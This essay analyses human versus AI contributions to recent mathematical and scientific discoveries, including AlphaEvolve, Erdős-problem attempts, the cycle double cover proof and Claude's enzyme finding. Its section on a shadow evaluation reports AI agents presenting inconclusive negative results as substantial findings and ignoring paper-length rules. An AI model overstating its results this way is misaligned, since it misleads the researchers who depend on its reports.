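FunSearch changed one function of up to about 20 lines. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite a file of several hundred lines, so the model can replace an algorithm that FunSearch's users would have written into the fixed part of the program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several.

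AlphaEvolve usually wrote programs that search for a mathematical object. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to try to improve on the best object found so far. People still wrote the evaluator, described the problem and supplied a simple starting program.

Georgiev and colleagues took up to a few hours on average to set up a problem, but they had practice and say they got better at prompting as they went. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts worked over many months to find the constraints and rewards that guided AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

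A scoring function can contain considerable insight. In one problem, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. An evaluator could count the touching pairs, but then two cylinders that almost touch would score no better than two that are far apart. Georgiev and colleagues used a score based on the distances, and the search was faster and more successful. This score is task-specific structure because it distinguishes near misses from other failures. They also had to guard against loopholes, such as those that arise when a condition should hold everywhere but the evaluator checks it only at sample points.

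According to Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem, and insightful advice in the prompt almost always helped. These are impressions from many runs, though one of their examples is closer to an experiment.

One example concerns Nikodym sets in a grid of *q* × *q* points, with arithmetic that wraps around at the edges. For every point in the grid, a Nikodym set must contain some whole line through that point, except perhaps the point itself. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. When *q* is the square of a prime, mathematicians know how to leave out about *q*^(3/2) points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of *q* log *q* points. The researchers then told it that *q*^(3/2) was possible. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually it matched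 the known result. For *q* = 101², ignoring constant factors, *q* log *q* is about 94,000 points and *q*^(3/2) is about a million.

The hint reveals that a better answer exists and how good it is, but not how to construct it. This lets the system recognise that its current answer is mediocre. Nobody can honestly give that hint for an open problem, though a person can guess.

In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve produced a promising but complicated Nikodym set that the mathematicians might not have tried as a starting point. They simplified it by hand into a better construction and supplied the proof.

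### When plain sampling does as well

If wording and scoring matter this much, the evolutionary search itself may matter less. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. The first method asks the model for many programs independently and keeps the best. The second generates 20 programs, shows the model three random ones that ran successfully, and repeats this for ten rounds before starting again. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models, the same prompts and a budget of $20 per problem.

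Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. The table shows four of the nine problems, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference.

| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Samples in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
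| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

The kissing number, which is how many equal spheres can touch a central one, is the clear exception, because none of the three methods came near AlphaEvolve's 593. But AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert knowledge in its setup, so the gap can't be credited to its search procedure alone.

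Gideoni and colleagues then changed the formulation of the uncertainty inequality. The usual version builds a function from a few standard polynomials, and the search adjusts their weights. They used eight polynomials instead of four and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With this formulation, all three methods reached 0.3482. The change improved the record by a further 0.0039, about twenty times the 0.0002 gained earlier from better searching.

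That is strong evidence that the formulation limited progress on this problem. The researchers also got worse results when they restricted the search on three other problems, but this is much less informative, because removing good solutions from a search is bound to worsen the best result it can find.

The prompt also affected the results. The circle-packing task is to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt includes the best known sum, a suggestion to put larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and the name of an optimisation routine. ShinkaEvolve reached its best result in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three with a minimal prompt. The same advice made both simple methods slightly worse. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that it was written to correct mistakes specific to ShinkaEvolve.

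*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its evolutionary system beat ShinkaEvolve and another rival on six of nine problems under matched conditions. So search procedures can differ in quality, but comparing evolutionary systems doesn't show that evolution beats plain sampling. The best evidence for evolution is from 2023, when FunSearch failed to complete the set of 3,003 vectors in any of five runs without evolution. Newer models may be able to write in one attempt what FunSearch's model reached only after many revisions, although the problems were also different.

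Given the baselines result, the search procedure deserves less credit, and the formulation, the prompt and the model deserve more. Even plain sampling relies on a model that can write good optimisation code, so the result doesn't show that people did most of the work. The study also didn't test whether a model could improve the formulation.

### From formal statements to ordinary text

Evaluators in program search compare constructions, but most theorems need a proof. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 performed at silver-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, after people had translated them into formal language. In 2025, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level working from problems in ordinary language.

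A translator has to decide what kind of object each word refers to, whether the natural numbers include zero, and exactly what the solver must prove. A translation can also reveal or hide a route to the solution, as when McCarthy described the chessboard without its colours. A faithful translation of an Olympiad problem mostly settles ambiguities and contains no idea for the proof. But working out what a problem means is part of structuring it, and Deep Think took over that part.

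The change also removed the automatic check. Lean can check a formal proof, but a person has to read a proof in English, so some of the human work moved from before the run to after it. Combining systems can sometimes restore the automatic check. For one of the 67 problems, AlphaEvolve found a construction, Deep Think wrote a proof about it, and AlphaProof translated that proof into Lean. Georgiev and colleagues could do this only when the proof was simple enough.

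Olympiad problems are carefully worded and have known solutions. Open problems often lack both advantages, so interpretation becomes a larger part of the task.

### Gemini on 700 Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of questions, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. In December 2025, a team ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened to its answers:

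| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker judged possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the problem that Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new, in whole or in part | 4 |

Of the nine correct answers that weren't new, five were published solutions that Aletheia identified, and four were arguments that it seems to have worked out itself but that people later found in the literature. Feng and colleagues thought that none of the four new results would make a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of student exercises. They conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

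Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers solved a problem that Erdős hadn't intended. Often a technical term had two valid meanings, and nobody had given Aletheia the definitions on Bloom's site. Supplying them would have clarified the problem without helping with the proof. Other statements contained copying errors or had been wrong from the start. For problem 75, the site had copied Erdős's paper accurately, but his own wording was flawed. To suspect that such a statement is wrong, a reader needs a sense of what would have interested Erdős, which people provided in this study.

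The longest step was checking whether each solution was new and addressed the intended question. At one stage the team counted nine new solutions, but further review reduced that to four. This work came after the model had finished, so it determined which answers the team could call discoveries but didn't help the model find any proof. Reporting only those four would have hidden the 137 flawed answers that people also had to read.

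### GPT-6 Astra under a fixed budget

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) set out to test models on open problems under controlled conditions. They address the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that announcements of AI successes leave out failures and costs, and don't make clear how much mathematicians guided the work.

Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered among the most difficult and interesting Erdős problems still open in August 2026. Each is stated in Lean, and the system must prove or disprove it. In the original FrontierMath, a program compares the solver's answer with a known one. Nobody knows whether these 68 conjectures are true, and their statements don't indicate whether to look for a proof or a disproof.

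People interpreted the problems, whereas Aletheia had been left to do this itself. Fifty of the conjectures already had translations, and when a conjecture had several, Bloom picked the one that best represented the problem. Software translated the other 18, and Bloom checked them. The harness supplied only general-purpose support: Lean, mathematical software, 476,000 papers dated up to 2022, and helper agents. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

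A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none. Across further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings, Astra resolved five in total, at a cost of more than $220,000. Astra disproved problem 74, one of its two successes in the main run, in all six attempts, using what seem to be three different arguments.

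The 3% score isn't comparable with Aletheia's four new results out of 700, because Bloom picked difficult problems after other AI systems had solved many easier ones. The score may also miss some correct arguments, because the proofs had to be written in Lean.

Problem 1 dates from 1931. Astra disproved it for $405, which was over the budget. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in a set of *n* such numbers, the largest can't fall below some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra showed that the largest can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^*n*.

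Problem 74 concerns infinite graphs, networks of points joined by edges. Suppose that for any *n* points of the graph, deleting a few of the edges between them makes it possible to colour the points with two colours so that no two neighbours match. The number of deleted edges may grow with *n*, but only extremely slowly. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours. Astra proved that three colours are enough if the number of deleted edges grows slowly enough. Its proof deletes edges in stages, colours the remaining graph with two colours, and then restores the edges in stages while repairing the colouring. The task did not describe these stages or indicate that the expected answer was wrong, so Astra devised the decomposition itself.

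### The cycle double cover prompt

OpenAI used a more elaborate prompt to produce its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had tried to prove for about 50 years. The conjecture says that every finite graph without a bridge (an edge whose removal would disconnect part of the graph) has a collection of cycles that together use each edge exactly twice. On a cube, the outlines of the six faces do this, since each edge borders two faces. The conjecture is difficult to prove for graphs that don't come with faces.

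OpenAI published its instructions to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”*. They contain several kinds of help:

| Part of the prompt | Kind of help |
|---|---|
| Exact definitions, such as counting two parallel edges as a cycle | Settles ambiguities |
| An instruction to assume that a complete proof exists | Chooses which side to argue |
| A list of approaches, including flow formulations and embeddings | Partly task-specific |
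| A list of likely errors, such as mistaking a closed trail that repeats an edge for a cycle | Task-specific |
| Rules for running up to 64 agents, such as keeping early attempts independent | General-purpose |

The prompt contains no lemma and doesn't identify which approach will work. Its list of approaches would apply to many graph theory problems, so it narrows the search only a little. The list of errors is more valuable because it describes gaps that a person familiar with the conjecture would look for in a false proof. This helps the agents reject bad arguments more than it helps them find a good one.

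Telling the model to assume a proof exists resembles the Nikodym hint, except that OpenAI couldn't have known that a proof existed. If the conjecture had been false, the instruction would have kept 64 agents trying to prove a false statement. Astra had no such instruction in *FrontierMath Erdős*, where two of its five resolutions were disproofs. An instruction to prove every conjecture would have ruled out those two. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* credits telling the model not to give up. Testing that would require repeated runs with and without the instruction, and further runs without the lists of approaches and errors.

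The prompt also told the model to spend at least eight hours before giving up. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* puts the actual time at just under an hour. A published prompt is much better than an undisclosed one, but like an interaction card, it doesn't record earlier prompts that failed or other conjectures the model didn't solve.

OpenAI released the proof as *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*. The Decoder reports that Bloom praised it but criticised its lack of citations. One specialist's praise is encouraging, though it is weaker evidence than a referee's report or a proof checked in Lean. A Lean check would settle whether the argument is correct, but not how much of it came from earlier work, which is hard to judge without citations.

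### Choosing problems and judging results

The contributions in these cases divide as follows:

| Case | People supplied | The system supplied |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch on cap sets | Problem, evaluator, skeleton, later restriction to symmetrical sets | Priority functions, including the one that revealed the symmetry |
| AlphaEvolve | Problem, evaluator, starting program, advice | Search programs and constructions |
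| AlphaProof in 2024 | Formal statements | Formal proofs |
| Aletheia on Erdős problems | List of problems, final checking, literature search | Interpretation, arguments, first round of checking |
| Astra on Erdős problems | Selection, formal statements, tools, budget | Choice to prove or disprove, arguments, formal proofs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on cycle double covers | Conjecture, side to argue, lists of approaches and errors | The proof |

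People chose the problem in every row, which counts as structuring in a limited sense because it sets the test for success. The system can also infer that an expert found the question worth asking, much as a coding agent can infer from a bug report that something is wrong. But the choice of problem 74 did not give Astra a representation to work in or steps to follow. Choosing the problem is a small contribution if the question is who solved a stated problem, but it can be a large one if the question is who did the research.

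Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. Systems now do some of this discovery within a proof, as Astra did when it divided problem 74 into stages. None of the systems discussed here chose which conjecture to work on. AM did choose its own topics in the 1970s, but it judged how interesting they were by rules that Lenat had written.

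Judging a result after the proof is finished comes too late to structure the problem for the system, but it can change how people see the problem. Astra disproved problem 1 with a sequence of matrices. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found that version more natural.

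## Human and machine contributions in science and AI research

A mathematical conjecture has its own test for success, because a proof either establishes it or doesn't. In the natural sciences and AI research, somebody has to decide what counts as a good answer, as well as which question to ask, which hypothesis to pursue and which data to use. Companies announcing an AI discovery usually describe the hypothesis in detail and the other three decisions only briefly.

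### Repeats beside an enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists", had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). The system contains a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The enzyme's gene is beside a gene for a protein of unknown function and a row of regularly spaced DNA repeats. This layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

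News reports and Anthropic's own preprint make it possible to reconstruct the search.

1. People chose the enzyme family and a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. They gave Claude five known reverse transcriptases and asked for "interesting new examples", a phrase quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.
2. They also directed the agents towards undescribed partner genes next to the enzyme. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, a Czech report, the instructions never mentioned repeats.
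3. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme, narrowed these to about 3,500 candidates, and picked 20 for closer study.
4. One agent sent another to check the DNA just in front of an unusual group of these genes. The second agent read the sequence as plain text and noticed a short pattern that kept returning. It measured the gaps, compared the pattern with known systems, and wrote a report for people to review.
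5. People ran the laboratory experiments.

People therefore posed the question and gave some of the guidance on where to look. Telling the agents to examine an enzyme's neighbours is task-specific structure, because biologists already knew that these enzymes often work with partners encoded nearby. But people left the agents to decide what counted as interesting. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in their preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that ordinary search software sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it misses anything unusual outside them. If their account of the run is right, the agent picked out a feature that nobody had listed, which is a real part of structuring the problem.

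Part of the system was already known. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 paper had described such an enzyme in one virus, and a stretch of noncoding DNA beside it. Anthropic accepts that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, the company claims only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the additional protein.

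### The Copenhagen group's objection

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes even the narrower claim. He told the New York Times, in a report The Irish Times reprinted as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that his group had studied the same systems for four years. He first came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he had advised included them in a patent filing the following year. He says his group recognised the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, but hadn't published them.

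Mestre had also shared this work with Claude. He used it for code, drafts and administration, and gave it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He is concerned that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them.

If Mestre's dates are right, his group found the repeats before Claude did, but Claude's agents could still have found them independently. The records of the run support that possibility. The agent had the DNA in front of it when it remarked on the repeats, and Yoon and colleagues traced the remark to internal signals in the model that respond to repeated DNA in general. This is good evidence that the model can notice repeats, but weaker evidence about why the agents focused on this stretch of DNA, because something learned in training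 could have made it seem more promising.

Mestre's evidence can also be read in more than one way. He doubts that agents could have found such rare systems so quickly, and he was struck that they used the same 2022 experiment his group had analysed. But anyone investigating whether these viruses use the repeats would have a reason to look at that experiment, and Mestre allows that it could be a coincidence. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system, so several groups were working close to the same finding.

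Outsiders can't check what Anthropic trained the model on, and the company's scientists did not describe their precise prompts, according to the New York Times report. Someone could avoid both problems by inserting artificial repeats beside a few enzymes in a copy of the database and running the agents again. Nobody could have described those repeats to Claude beforehand, so finding them would show that the agents can detect such repeats without being told about them.

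### Google's AI co-scientist and the London group

A 2025 case raised the same worry, although this test was meant to check whether an AI system's answer matched unpublished work. Google's AI co-scientist is a set of agents, built on its Gemini models, that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London gave it a question whose answer they had found in the laboratory but not yet published. The question was how the same small pieces of DNA, which spread between bacteria by using parts from viruses, had reached so many bacterial species.

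Their answer was that the DNA packs itself into its own shell and attaches tails from different viruses. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so using different tails lets the DNA enter more species. The co-scientist produced a list of hypotheses in two days, and its top-ranked one matched this answer. Penadés asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

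New Scientist reported in 2025 that the material given to the system included a 2023 paper in which the same group had already described these pieces of DNA as stealing tails from viruses. The group had assumed at the time that the tails came only from viruses infecting the same cell. The remaining step was to drop that assumption, which New Scientist suggested the system may have done simply by overlooking it. Penadés agreed that the pieces of the answer had all been published separately, and credited the system with putting them together.

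That fairly describes a useful contribution, but a much smaller one than solving in two days a problem that had taken people years. Those years included discovering the tail-stealing and doing the experiments that confirmed the new idea. Running the co-scientist many times with and without the 2023 paper would show how much of the hypothesis came from that paper.

| Decision | Enzyme system, 2026 | AI co-scientist, 2025 |
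|---|---|---|
| Question | People asked for new systems of one enzyme family | People asked how the DNA reaches many species |
| Hypothesis | Agents noticed the repeats and linked them to the two genes | The system combined published findings |
| Data | People chose the database; agents found a relevant earlier experiment | Published papers, including the group's own |
| Measure of success | Agents ranked candidates; people reviewed and tested them | Agreement with the group's unpublished result |

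### Unpublished questions graded by their authors

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about personas, and the other was about TabPFN, a model for data in tables. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and the original authors then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission.

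Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, further credit for running experiments, and full web access. The agents did all the engineering without human help. Both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The highest mark on any criterion was 3 out of 4, for the originality of the personas paper.

The agents proposed directions that closely resembled the original authors' own, so a lack of initial ideas doesn't explain the rejections. They went wrong in choosing data and in judging what would settle the question. They tested their hypotheses on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated artificially, and gave up the hypotheses when the results were negative. The datasets were too small to rule anything out, but the agents presented the negative results as substantial findings.

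They also failed to recover. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They had instructions to send drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance through dozens of revisions, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. They didn't find a better design even when they knew what was wrong, much as the first steps of a successful run hadn't helped Corral's agents identify an unknown molecule. The agents also stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent and ignored rules about paper length.

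The authors supplied a good question that they had worked on for months. The instructions also gave general-purpose support by specifying how long to explore and how often to seek reviews. The agents still failed in both cases, which is evidence that a good question and competent engineering are not enough.

Two papers are too few to establish a failure rate. The reviewers also knew that an agent had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the papers were too poor for such bias to matter. They also repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the first harness is unlikely to explain them. They did not give a human researcher the same six days. It would also help to give the agents the original authors' datasets and standard of evidence. If the papers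 then improved sharply, the agents' weakness would be in choosing datasets and setting a standard of evidence.

### How far agents' methods are from human ones

In *When AI Designs AI* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), people made those decisions in advance. The study covered six tasks, such as identifying birds in photographs and forecasting the weather, each with fixed data, fixed scoring and a ranking of published human methods. The agents only had to design a method. Six agents attempted each task with and without a folder of reference papers and code, making 72 configurations.

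Ten configurations matched or beat the best human result, eight of them on one task, labelling the emotions in short texts, and one each on tasks about birds and weather. An agent could submit up to ten solutions, see the score of each and keep the best. On the emotions task, the best human score was 0.552 and the eight successful configurations scored between 0.555 and 0.564, so keeping the best of several scores may account for some of the narrower wins. However, each configuration had only 24 hours on a single, fairly old graphics processor, which may have held the agents back.

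To find out how original the methods were, Yang and colleagues divided the methods for each task into modules, which are stages such as preparing the data or combining predictions. They listed the choices that human methods had made for each module. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which their choices differ, and an agent's distance from human work is its distance from the nearest human method. Here is an invented example with four modules:

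| Method | Data | Model | Training goal | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | Rescaled | Transformer | Squared error | One model |
| Human B | Rescaled | Linear | Absolute error | Average of several |
| Agent | Rescaled | Transformer | Squared error | Average of several |

The agent's method differs from A in one module and from B in two, so its distance is 1. No person had used this exact combination, but every choice in it came from a human method.

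In the study, 45.3% of the agents' methods had a distance of zero, and another 28.4% had a distance of one. Yang and colleagues also report that 96.8% of the methods fell within "human-derived" design spaces. This is weaker evidence of borrowing than it appears, because the researchers added an agent's new choices for existing modules to those spaces. Within the spaces, 95.3% of the individual choices had already appeared in human methods, which is a better measure of borrowing.

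The agents seem to have based these choices mainly on what they learned in training. Those with the reference folder opened only 5.4% of its papers, and two of the 60 configurations with internet access searched for existing methods for their task. The data-curation agents had also used familiar strategies until their instructions required something else.

The harness affected originality too. Codex and a research system called MLEvolve both ran GPT-5.5, but only 16.4% of MLEvolve's methods were within a distance of one, compared with at least 68% for Codex and every other agent. MLEvolve's methods generally scored worse, so their greater distance brought no benefit. MLEvolve also had no internet access, but the other agents used theirs so little that this probably doesn't explain the difference.

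The distance depends on how the researchers defined the modules. Dividing one module into three could turn a distance of one into three, and a trivial substitution counts as much as a major one. A low distance is also hard to interpret without knowing how far new human papers usually are from earlier ones. If most of them also change one module, the agents behaved much like ordinary researchers in this respect. Larger departures can succeed, since the best weather method beat the human record at a distance of three.

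### The laboratories' own measures

AI companies have begun to publish figures for how much of their research their models do. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. By this definition, they also choose the question and much of what counts as an answer before the system starts.

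Help Net Security reported in the same month that more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks, so the system must have completed an even smaller share of all such tasks alone. If it succeeded on 80% of them, for example, it did fewer than 40% without help. Counts of interventions also don't show how much each one contributed.

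Another OpenAI claim is hard to check because it lacks detail. In July the company said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page technical document on the models doesn't mention this contribution.

Anthropic's index tries to cover all of the company's AI research and development. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" refers to a level called AL4, at which Claude leads the work under human supervision. It doesn't mean that Claude works without people or decides what Anthropic should study. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings.

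The increase is large enough that some real change is likely, but the exact share is much less certain. A model may rate the work of a closely related model generously. If it judges from written records, it may also miss a decision that people made in conversation, such as which of two projects to drop. Claude's share also depends on which projects are counted, and it can rise even if people do as much as before. If people complete 100 projects and Claude leads 35 additional small ones that nobody would otherwise have attempted, Claude leads 35 of 135 projects, or 26%.

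### Why cases can't give a general share

A case report can show that something is possible. For example, a single run in which an agent picks out an unlisted pattern refutes the claim that agents never do this. If the report includes the prompts and a full log, readers can also see which of the four decisions people made and when.

Failed attempts often go unreported in science, as in mathematics, so averaging such reports wouldn't give the models' share of the work. Kirgis and colleagues describe a better case, in which the developers of the AI Scientist-v2 system disclosed that they had submitted three papers to a workshop and that one had scored above the acceptance threshold. But conference reviewing is erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

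The cases also have no common unit for measuring contributions. The agents did almost all of the enzyme search, measured by the number of sequences examined. But they would have had nothing to search for without the choice of enzyme family, and that choice alone would have produced no result in that run. When neither side achieves anything alone, Shapley's method splits the credit equally between them, regardless of how much work each did.

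A better baseline would be what people achieve without the model, but people who work without it are becoming hard to find. Mestre's group is the obvious human comparison for the enzyme discovery, but it had been using Claude in its research for three years.
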